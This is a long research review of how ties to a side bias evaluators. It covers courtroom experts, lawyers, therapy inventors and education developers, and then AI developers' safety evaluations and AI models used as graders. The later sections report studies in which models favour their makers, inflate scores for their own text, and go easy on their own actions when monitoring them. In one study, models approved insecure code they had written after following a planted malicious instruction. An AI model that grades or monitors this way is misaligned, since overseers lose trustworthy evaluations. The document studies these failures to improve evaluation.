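Courtroom experts have a similar problem. They tend to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them, which forensic psychologists call "adversarial allegiance". Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues found signs of it in real trials of sex offenders, where prosecution experts gave the same offenders higher risk scores than defence experts did. But lawyers could have caused this by choosing experts who already agreed with them.

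Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files. The researchers randomly split the experts into two groups and misled one into believing they were working for the prosecution and the other for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert spent 15 minutes with a retired lawyer who pretended to represent one side and gave a pep talk to match.

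The experts used two common scoring tools. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathic traits on a scale that goes up to 40 and requires much judgement. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will offend again, is more standardised. On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error would produce less than 3% of the time. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, so strict scoring rules may reduce this kind of bias without eliminating it.

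Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a repost of an account by a blogger who had spoken to the researchers, reports that prosecution experts' PCL-R scores for one offender ranged from about 12 to 35, and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. In a single case, the choice of expert could therefore matter more than the side the expert was on, so the bias is clearest over many verdicts.

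The experiment doesn't fully separate affiliation from money. The experts received the same fee whatever scores they gave, but the lawyer hinted that they might get more paid work, according to the researchers' project report on Grantome, a website about research grants. An expert who wanted that work had a financial reason to please the lawyer. The study is good evidence that experienced professionals can favour a side even when they use established tools, but weaker evidence that affiliation alone is enough to cause this.

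In follow-up surveys, the experts all agreed that adversarial allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it themselves. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners were most at risk, and older experts thought the same of younger ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes other surveys in which forensic evaluators considered their colleagues more biased than themselves and named willpower and introspection as ways to correct bias. The agents in Moore's experiments did admit to some bias, but introspection would have removed only about a third of the gap between them.

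### Lawyers and debaters

Spamann's own experiment involved no money. Over six semesters, 391 law students at two leading American universities took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one acted as the judge. Afterwards, they predicted anonymously which side would win in the real Supreme Court. Half of the government's advocates predicted a government win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of the defendant's advocates. In most semesters, the students had learned their roles at most about 40 minutes earlier.

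In the last two semesters, half the students saw a message before making their prediction. It told them that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message and 31 points among those who learned their roles in class but did not see it. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Earlier studies of people without legal training had more success with harder exercises, such as writing down the weaknesses of their own case.

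Spamann's students had no particular incentive to predict accurately, so some may not have tried hard to be neutral. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) addressed this problem in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, which reports ten experiments with 3,104 participants. An incentive to argue for someone changed people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment, even when they could earn money for true beliefs. It also changed the beliefs of professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent this.

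Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions where the organisers choose each debater's side at random. Debaters became more confident in their side's position and more likely to believe factual claims that supported it. They began to persuade themselves before the debate started. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing both sides' arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

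Unlike AI evaluators, advocates are supposed to make the best case for one side. Dan Simon, Douglas Stenstrom and Stephen Read ran an experiment with a task much closer to an evaluator's than giving a speech is. According to the USC Gould School of Law, they asked about 300 people to find out what had happened in a fictitious case, and randomly chose which side each person would investigate for. Spamann includes the experiment among those that found bias toward the assigned side.

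### Failures and weak effects

Other experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Sauerland and colleagues asked participants to act as expert witnesses and sent them letters from either the defence or the prosecution. The letters influenced participants' judgements, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not reproduce the effect using the same letters and case materials.

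Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how experts assess witness statements. Participants judged whether a child's allegation of sexual abuse was credible, after receiving a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average credibility rating was about 20 among those working for the defence, 27 among those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 among those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .060). When judging which evidence was most important, participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did, but neither group differed significantly from the court's.

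The study had fewer participants than the planned minimum of 206, so it may have missed a real but modest effect on the ratings. The positive result is also hard to interpret, because the defence's letter emphasised evidence against the allegation while the court's mentioned evidence on both sides. Participants may therefore have responded to what they read rather than to whom they were working for. In-house AI evaluators probably experience both influences, since their colleagues are more likely to give them one side of the argument.

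Half the participants compared the possible explanations in a structured table, a technique intelligence analysts use to avoid favouring their first idea. Using the table did not significantly change their ratings or their choice of evidence.

The clearest effects generally come from experiments in which people argued for a side or advised it before giving their own opinion. When people only assessed evidence for a side, the effects were usually smaller or less consistent, as with Moore's auditors and the German participants. Murrie's experts are an exception, but they had been given a hint of future work. This pattern suggests that belonging to a side has a modest effect and that speaking for it adds to the bias, although none of these experiments compared the two directly. The evaluator in the reference case belongs to a side but does not have to speak for it. An evaluator who also defends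 the company's safety record at conferences would be much more like Moore's agents.

### Why a tie might change a judgement

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these results, but the experiments do not show which is right. This matters because some would apply more to the reference case than others would.

One explanation is perspective-taking. Moore and colleagues suggest that agents first read information from their client's point of view and then find it hard to reread it neutrally. This would clearly apply to an in-house evaluator, who hears about a model as a colleague of the people building it, probably long before testing it. Spamann thinks the students might have stayed more neutral if they had studied the case before learning their roles. An insider rarely has that opportunity, unlike an outsider who comes to the model fresh.

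Another explanation is selective recall. People who have argued for a position remember the arguments for it more easily, so those arguments influence their later judgements more. The reference evaluator has not argued that the model is safe, but may often have heard colleagues explain why an alarming result was probably a fault in the test. Those explanations will come to mind when the next alarming result appears. Selective recall therefore partly applies to the evaluator, and the effect would be stronger in a company where nobody argues the other side.

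People also tend to shift their judgements toward the known preferences of those they answer to. Moore and colleagues cite research in which auditors who felt accountable to a client were more likely to give a favourable report than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm. The reference evaluator is accountable to a company that presumably wants to release its model, even though the evaluator's job and pay are secure. This accountability need not always favour release, since an evaluator whose manager is known to value early warnings could become too ready to report a danger. Accountability also cannot fully explain Moore's results, because the clients never saw the agents' private valuations.

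People who have said something in public may change their private beliefs to match, because they don't want to think of themselves as hypocrites. This pressure is mostly absent from the reference case at first, because evaluators testing their first model have no earlier verdict to defend. After they have called several models safe, a dangerous result may suggest that they missed something before, which gives them a reason to doubt the result. The debaters persuaded themselves before they spoke, which is evidence that bias can arise without a past statement, although they knew they would soon have to make one.

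A small bias can also spread from one judgement to others. *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) proposes that this happens through "coherence-based reasoning", in which people adjust their judgements about a case until they fit together. An evaluator who already suspects that a model is below the threshold might interpret a borderline benchmark, a staff survey and an odd interview answer as support for that suspicion, then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" partly because experiments have found that the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a motive to favour their former side. If the same is true outside the laboratory, leaving a developer would not immediately make someone neutral about its models.

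Moore and colleagues also suggest why pay made so little difference in their experiment. People who favour a client for money can tell themselves that they did it for the money, so they have less need to change their beliefs. People who do it out of loyalty or social pressure lack that explanation, and may come to believe what they said. If this is right, bias could be harder for an evaluator to notice when it comes from friendship than from owning shares. But they suggested this to explain a null result in a small experiment, so it is still only a hypothesis.

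The reference case therefore involves perspective-taking and accountability, some selective recall and, over time, pressure to be consistent. A professional evaluator may also have years of practice, colleagues who check the work and a reputation that an obvious mistake would damage, all of which could reduce the bias. Moore and colleagues say that perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to professionals is that their participants faced no threat of punishment for fraud. They doubt that such threats would exactly cancel the bias, because punishment is distant and uncertain while a client's wishes are immediate.

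The experimental ties were also far weaker than real ones. Spamann's students typically had their roles for less than an hour, and Murrie's experts met their supposed employer for 15 minutes, whereas an employee may spend years at a developer. The students who had their roles for five days were no more biased than those who had them for half an hour, so bias may not simply grow with time. Better evidence about lasting ties comes from people who evaluate therapies and social programmes they developed themselves.

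## When makers evaluate their own programmes: therapy, crime prevention and education

The inventor of a therapy may spend years refining, teaching and defending it, and then run the trial that tests it. Nobody assigns inventors to trials at random, so researchers collect finished trials, note who ran each one and pool the results, a technique called meta-analysis. They can see whether inventors report larger benefits than outsiders do, but finding out why is much harder.

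### Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy

Psychologists use the term "researcher allegiance" for a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is the best one. Raters usually infer it from details in the published report, such as an author having invented the therapy or trained the therapists. Therapists always know which treatment they are giving, so therapy trials lack one of drug trials' main protections against wishful thinking.

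Estimates of how much allegiance matters vary widely. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, combined three measures of allegiance and found that they explained 69% of the variation in outcomes. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .262 between allegiance and outcome, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation.

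Part of the disagreement may come from how loosely people use the term "allegiance". *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* describes it as anything from writing the treatment manual to having run a trial that favoured the treatment. If raters count having run such a trial as allegiance, some of the correlation between allegiance and good results is true by definition. Munder's team also found that the correlation varied with the reviewers' own commitment to the idea that allegiance causes bias, so people who study allegiance may be biased by their own.

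*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) gives the most detailed breakdown. It covers 240 randomised trials from 30 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database, a respected collection of medical reviews. Most of the trials compared a therapy with a waiting list, usual care or something similar. Two raters, who did not look at the results, decided whether any author of each trial had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. Dragioti and colleagues then divided the therapy's odds ratio in the trials with such an author by its odds ratio in the other trials, so a figure above 1 means that researchers with these ties reported larger benefits.

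| Comparison | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1.31 | 1.03 to 1.66 |
| An author developed the therapy | 1.36 | 1.07 to 1.72 |
| An author developed it and also trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15 to 4.99 |
| Weaker ties, such as training or supervision alone | 0.64 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Trials that did not check how therapists delivered the therapy | 1.54 | 1.01 to 2.35 |
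| Trials that did check | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.56 |

An overall ratio of 1.31 means that if a therapy doubled the odds of recovery in trials by unattached researchers, it would multiply them by about 2.6 in trials by attached ones. The results varied a lot, and in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses the unattached researchers reported the larger benefits. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most heavily studied type, the ratio was 1.07, which could easily be due to chance.

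*Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers' allegiance explained 12% of the variation in results across 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which are about equally effective. If allegiance merely reflected real differences between treatments, it should have predicted nothing here. This is good evidence against the objection that researchers prefer certain therapies because those therapies work, although an inventor might also have delivered their own version better than the rival one.

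A researcher can also favour a therapy by comparing it with a weaker one, even if the trial's arithmetic is correct. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress. They found that researchers' allegiance to a therapy was more strongly associated with results when the trial's methods were weak. Differences in how well conceived the two treatments were accounted for part of the association.

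Researchers have often compared humanistic therapy with a treatment they favoured. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* found that many researchers who tested humanistic therapy had an allegiance to another approach, and that many trials used versions of it that were not genuine treatments. It cites earlier work in which non-directive supportive therapy, a humanistic approach, was as effective against depression as other therapies once the analysis controlled for allegiance. The paper attributes the pattern to people's tendency to believe in their own ideas, not to deliberate distortion.

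### Two explanations from criminology

Criminologists found the same pattern in programmes meant to stop people reoffending. Across 300 randomised trials, evaluators with great influence over how staff delivered the programme reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators. Eleven of the twelve earlier meta-analyses on the question had found a difference in the same direction.

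In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner asked whether conflicts of interest could explain why makers get better results than independent evaluators. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009), a reply to Eisner, sets out the two explanations he considered. On the "cynical view", makers bias the analysis in favour of their programme, for instance through the outcome measures they choose or the results they leave unpublished. On the "high fidelity view", makers get better results because they make sure staff deliver the programme properly. Eisner listed four programmes whose makers had found benefits that independent trials did not, but he also noted that many programmes had passed independent tests.

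Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang think the choice between these two views is too narrow. Makers may pick places where they can already tell that the local staff are competent, so the staff's competence would not be due to the maker. Independent evaluators may also be biased against a programme, because they see themselves as prosecutors or expect a negative result to attract more attention. Sherman and Strang's example is an experiment with police patrols in Kansas City in the 1970s. Robbery changed substantially, but the study covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to establish that the change was real, and the independent evaluators reported that patrols had no effect on crime. A later trial with 110 locations reached the opposite conclusion. The first team may simply have made the common mistake of treating "not significant" as "no effect", but their conclusion misled the field for almost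 two decades.

They also offer a counterexample from their own work, in which they reported worse results than independent evaluators did. They designed a series of trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders discuss the crime with the people it affected. In the four Australian trials they analysed themselves, offenders who attended conferences had, on average, the same reconviction rate as the control groups. In eight trials in Britain and the United States analysed by other people, the conferences reduced reconvictions by 0.19 standard deviations, a small but useful amount.

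This shows that makers don't always judge their own programmes favourably, but the comparison is imperfect. The Australian police forces had more trouble delivering the conferences, and some of the offenders were Aboriginal people, who reacted very badly to them. Sherman had also told the Australian police that he was the independent evaluator, so someone could reasonably count those trials as independent evaluations. The British result, in turn, was not entirely independent of the makers. When the government asked them to comment on the evaluators' draft, Sherman recommended counting how often people reoffended as well as whether they did so at all. The lead evaluator, Joanna Shapland, agreed, and the added analysis showed 27% fewer reconvictions. His advice may well have been statistically sound, but the programme's designer still proposed the analysis that made it look successful.

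### Makers and sellers in education

The What Works Clearinghouse is the American education department's public archive of good studies of teaching programmes, meant to help schools decide what to buy. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used the archive to compare studies carried out or paid for by a programme's developer with studies by independent researchers. Wolf and colleagues controlled for features of the studies and programmes that could affect the results, and found that developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent studies of the same programme.

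The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research: widespread bias* gives more detail about a 2019 draft of this work. The draft covered 96 independent studies and 73 by developers, some from as far back as 1984. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, but they are the most useful part of the sample because comparing studies of the same programme rules out the possibility that developers simply have better products to test. In the draft, developers' studies of those programmes tended to report gains about 80% larger than independent studies did.

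Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results. A government or charity that funds a study usually expects a report even if the programme failed, but a company can leave its report unpublished. Wolf told the Hechinger Report that a developer might describe a failed trial as a "pilot". The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan recalled a study that dropped struggling students from the programme group if they did not finish the programme but kept similar students in the control group, which would make even a useless programme look good.

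Developers also often write their own tests. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found that effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Effects were also larger, by a similar margin, in small trials than in large ones and in published articles than in unpublished documents, so who wrote the test is only one of several things that can inflate a result. Some of the difference between tests may also have an innocent explanation, because a test written for a programme may detect real learning that a general exam misses. But if students who did not take the programme never studied that material, the test mostly confirms that people know more about what they were taught.

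Wolf does not think fraud is the usual explanation. She said developers are proud of their products and "want a study that puts the best face forward".

### What would separate the two views

If the high-fidelity view is right, makers should get better results than independent teams only where the makers deliver the programme better, and more faithful delivery should improve results whoever does the evaluation. If the cynical view is right, makers should report better results even when delivery is identical. The gap should be largest where evaluators have the most freedom, such as when they can choose the test, decide whom to exclude or withhold the report.

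Dragioti's comparison of trials that did and did not check delivery does not settle whether makers get better results because of bias or because their therapists are better trained. Allegiance made no difference to the average result in trials that checked whether therapists were following the treatment as designed. In a separate regression, this check helped to explain the variation between meta-analyses, though the result was only just significant (p = .042). Dragioti and colleagues interpret this as a sign of bias, arguing that a real advantage should not vanish under closer inspection. But an advantage that came from better training should also shrink once everybody checks that therapists are delivering the treatment properly. Careful researchers may also be more likely both to check delivery and to avoid other mistakes.

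There is good evidence that delivery matters. Across more than 500 studies of preventive programmes, well-run programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly run ones, more than enough to account for a gap of 1.7. Two of Eisner's four examples conflict on whether better delivery helps. Project ALERT, a drug-prevention course for schools, had no overall effect when independent researchers tested it, but a later analysis found benefits in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. Reconnecting Youth, which brings together teenagers at risk of drug use, increased harmful behaviour in independent tests, and the harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely, so better delivery is unlikely to have helped.

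Some of the other findings are difficult to explain by better delivery. Good teaching does not make an unfavourable report go missing or remove weak students from one side of a comparison. The difference in results between experimenters' tests and independent ones also points to evaluators' choices, though a closely matched test can be more sensitive. Munder's result about weak methods fits the cynical view best, because a looser design leaves more room for such choices.

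Both explanations are probably true, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. "Cynical" is a misleading name for the first, since it includes people who sincerely think that a disappointing trial was badly run or that their own test is the fairest. The evidence for the first explanation is strongest for decisions about what to compare, count and publish. The evidence is much weaker for the narrower claim that makers misread their results, the kind of error that the laboratory experiments on assigned sides tried to isolate.

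For a school choosing a programme, the distinction matters less than one might expect, because a maker's trial can be accurate and still overstate the benefit the school will get. The programme may work less well when an overworked teacher runs it from a manual than when its inventor is there to help.

### Whether money explains the pattern

Makers often sell their programmes. A psychologist who invents a therapy may earn money from books, training courses and speaker's fees, and a company that publishes a reading programme profits from good results. The salaried evaluator in the reference case gains nothing of this kind, so if the effect of makers evaluating their own programmes came entirely from such income, we could infer little from it about that evaluator.

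None of these analyses separates royalties or commissioning from mere involvement. According to the Hechinger Report, Wolf's "developer" category included inventors, distributors, their employees and outside researchers whom the developer had paid. The reference evaluator, as an employee, would fall into this category, but the published figures do not report employees separately. Dragioti's team recorded whether an author had developed or taught a therapy, but not whether the author made money from it. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* reports that information about evaluators' financial gains was hard to obtain, so its reviewers, who wanted to allow for conflicts of interest, instead noted whether a study's authors had developed the programme or evaluated it before.

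The same problem affects a later analysis by Eisner and Humphreys of programmes for parents and young families. They found larger effects where a conflict of interest seemed likely, but *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that money is not the whole explanation. First, criminology has a strong developer effect, even though Sherman and Strang estimate that only a minority of the crime-prevention practices researchers test earn licence revenue. That minority may still produce much of the effect. Second, Dragioti's ratio was 2.39 for inventors who also trained or supervised the therapists, compared with 1.36 for inventors generally. An inventor can sell a manual without training the therapists in a particular trial, so hands-on involvement may have an effect beyond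 that of ownership. But the higher figure comes from only six meta-analyses, has a very wide confidence interval, and could reflect better supervision as easily as stronger attachment.

Dragioti and colleagues also observe that financial conflicts in drug research roughly double the odds of a favourable result, and call this comparable with their own findings. But that figure measures how often studies favour the sponsor, while theirs measures how much larger the reported benefit is, so the comparison can't establish that belief biases researchers as much as money does.

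*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main standard for reporting randomised trials, counts authors' "personal interests and allegiances" as conflicts of interest, along with their ties to companies. If authors declared the two separately, researchers could eventually use those records to compare inventors who earn royalties with inventors who do not.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

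The closest counterpart to high fidelity in AI testing is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a task with a careless prompt may succeed with a better prompt, more attempts or the right software tools. Its developers often know which of these will help, but an outsider with a week of access may not.

In therapy and teaching, the maker's skill and the maker's bias both make the programme look more beneficial. In a test for dangerous abilities, they can push in opposite directions, because skill raises the measured danger while loyalty to the company gives the evaluator a reason to lower it. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and that this model can complete 60% with the best available prompting. An outside team with little experience of the model gets 40%. The developer's evaluator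 gets the full 60% but dismisses some untidy successes as flukes and reports 48%, which is biased but still closer to the truth than the outside team's figure. Both results fall below the threshold, and readers will probably take the agreement as confirmation that the model is not dangerous.

The usual comparison between makers and outsiders is therefore much less informative here. An education researcher who finds that programme developers report larger effects can at least suspect inflation. An AI developer that reports *more* danger than outsiders do may have tested the model better, and the difference is weak evidence about whether its evaluator was also somewhat lenient. If the developer reports less danger, one of the evaluations is probably flawed, but it could be the outsiders', if they counted successes too generously.

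For qualities that the developer wants to advertise, such as accuracy or good behaviour, an evaluator's skill at choosing prompts and loyalty to the company both improve the score, as they would for a reading programme. Tests of safeguards are more like tests for danger, since a skilled attacker finds more ways to make the model misbehave, while a loyal one may stop looking sooner. This leniency is hard to detect, because a report that lists three successful attacks looks the same whether the evaluator tried for two days or two months.

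The tests also differ in purpose. Schools want to know how a programme performs when ordinary staff run it, so a trial that relies on the maker's special skill is unrepresentative. Someone assessing whether a model could help to build a weapon needs to know what it can do when an expert uses it, since a determined user may eventually find the best prompts. That evaluation ought to include the kind of skill a developer has.

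The findings about evaluators' choices transfer more directly. AI developers also write many of their own tests, decide which failed runs to exclude and control much of what they publish. A developer's test may resemble the model's training material, which would exaggerate ability much as a programme's own exam does. But a developer that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability would benefit from a test that is too hard. Cheung and Slavin's doubling is a reason to ask who wrote the test, but it cannot predict which way an AI result will be wrong or by how much. The same applies to the ratios of 1.31 and 1.7, which come from trials on patients and schoolchildren.

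AI evaluations also have an advantage over therapy trials, because evaluators can run a model again and keep a complete record of what it did, while nobody can give the same patient the same course of therapy twice. A developer's team and an outside team could each run the same tests, and people from both teams could then score all the records without knowing who had produced them. If both groups of scorers gave the developer's runs higher scores, the developer's team was better at elicitation. If the developer's scorers were more lenient than the outsiders on the same records, that would suggest bias, or at least different standards, though the outsiders might be the ones who were wrong.

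Psychotherapy researchers have tried having supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of a trial. Rival AI companies could likewise each prepare their own model for a comparison, so that no model scored poorly because a competitor put little effort into prompting it. This would make a ranking fairer, but it would help less when a single model is judged against a risk threshold, because there may be no rival involved with a reason to try harder.

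## AI models as graders of their maker's systems

AI companies often use one model to score another's output. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios in which the tested model might deceive a user or help with something harmful, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's broadest alignment test, describes 2,300 sessions per model, which a separate judge model scores on about 30 kinds of behaviour. Anthropic relied on this audit when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the analyst Peter Wildeford's complaint that Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6.

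A model grader earns no money from its scores, but three biases could still skew them in its maker's favour. The model may favour the company that made it, favour text it wrote, or judge actions that appear to be its own more leniently. The evidence and the remedy differ for each bias.

### Favouring the maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their makers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. The questions came from 25 templates and covered, among other things, whether a story was accurate, how it reflected on the chief executive and whether the user should boycott the company. Other models then graded each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers kinder to the company. Finke and Casper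 registered their hypotheses and methods before running the tests.

A simple average would be misleading, because some models answer favourably about every company and some scandals really are minor. Finke and Casper therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for the tested model, the story, the grader and the template. Partiality is the remaining difference between how a company's models answer about their own company and how they answer about others. Suppose those models average 3.4 on stories about their maker and 3.0 on other stories, while other companies' models average the same on both sets. The gap is 0.4 on a scale that spans four points, so the partiality is roughly 0.1. A score of 1 would mean complete favouritism, 0 none, and −1 complete hostility to the maker.

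| Company | Partiality (95% interval) | Most partial model | Least partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | Grok 4.20, 0.183 | Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1, 0.130 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | DeepSeek V3.2, 0.133 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.048 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | Claude Sonnet 4, 0.057 | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.037 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | gpt-oss-120b, 0.047 | GPT-5.5, 0.031 |
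| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | Qwen3 235B, 0.015 | Qwen3.6 Flash, −0.003 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | Llama 4 Maverick, 0.017 | Llama 3 70B, −0.026 |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.000 | Gemma 4 31B, −0.025 |

Models from four of the seven companies favoured their makers. Grok 4.20's figure amounts to about 0.7 of a point on the five-point scale. The interval for Llama 4 Maverick runs from −0.006 to 0.039, so its small positive score could easily be due to chance. Finke and Casper point out that the newest model was the least partial at all four companies with an effect, but at xAI and OpenAI the difference from another model was negligible. Newer models may also be better at detecting that they are being tested.

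The Claude models' bias may work partly by making them more skeptical of stories about Anthropic. A keyword search for answers that doubted whether a story was real flagged 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% about other companies. People similarly demand more evidence for bad news about a friend. Claude Opus 4.7 also sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made it and that readers should discount its analysis accordingly, which no other company's models did.

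Grading a test is a different task from talking to a user about a scandal. Models from the same seven companies also graded the study's answers, and Finke and Casper checked whether they scored answers differently when the story concerned their own maker. The estimates ran from −0.005 to 0.016, and every interval included zero. This is reassuring but narrow, because the check compared scores by the company in the story, not the company whose model wrote the answer. Nobody told the graders which model they were scoring, so the result provides little evidence of how they would treat a transcript they knew came from their maker's model.

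### Favouring its own text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues reported signs of it in 2023, and in 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked it to models' ability to recognise their own writing. Those papers are now mostly of historical interest, because they tested old models and their methods could not easily distinguish favouritism from a correct verdict that the model's own answer was better.

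Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that a model that gets a hard question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one and had the judge choose again. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. When they reran the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. The remaining 10% was concentrated in certain models. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points on a general knowledge test, though that figure is based on only 50 questions.

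Newer models still seem to favor their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether computer code passed specific tests, which a program could check. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as it passed unrelated models' failing code. Its verdicts were 97% correct overall, so the ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' failing code. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in each of the three groups that had data for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and Qwen3 235B showed no self-preference. On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, enough to change a ranking of leading models.

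Developers usually grade a model with a related model rather than with the model itself, so favouritism within a model family matters more than self-favouritism. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that models and human experts gave to nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts, and found that models favoured both themselves and their relatives. In Pombal's medical test, the smallest Gemma model added about 8 points to the score of the next larger Gemma model, while GPT-5 took 1.5 points off the score of OpenAI's smaller open model. A company therefore cannot assume that it knows the size of its own grader's bias, or even whether the bias favours its models.

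Self-preference may depend less on the text than on what the grader is told about its author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. When the graders were not told who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for quality and each grader's general severity. It was 0.003 points after the researchers excluded two graders that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. In a second experiment, the graders were told that a selection was either their own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, whether or not it was true. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for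 selections labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

Anthropic has run a similar check on its own models by telling them that Claude had written the transcript they were grading. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, this changed scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and by more for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. So the size of the bias depends on which Claude model Anthropic uses as the grader.

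### Going easy on its own actions

AI agents often check their own actions, for example by reviewing code they just wrote. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the neutral version, a user presented the action in a fresh conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the others, the model rated the action either in the same response that produced it or in a follow-up turn.

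In tests, ten models generally rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared to be their own. In a coding test, ratings made in a fresh conversation were higher for working code than for faulty code about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated code in the same response that produced it, mainly because faulty code received higher ratings. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following a malicious instruction planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals that made a model's own action seem riskier were five to ten times rarer.

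The bias was much weaker when another model had produced the action, even if the conversation presented it as the grader's own. A developer that tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss most of the problem. Stating who had written the code also made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. The apparent conflict with Chae's result may come from the two teams describing similar effects differently, since Chae's 0.43 points is only about 7% of a seven-point scale. Judging whether code is secure also leaves less room for taste than judging ingredients for a story.

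### Whether a trained tendency is partiality

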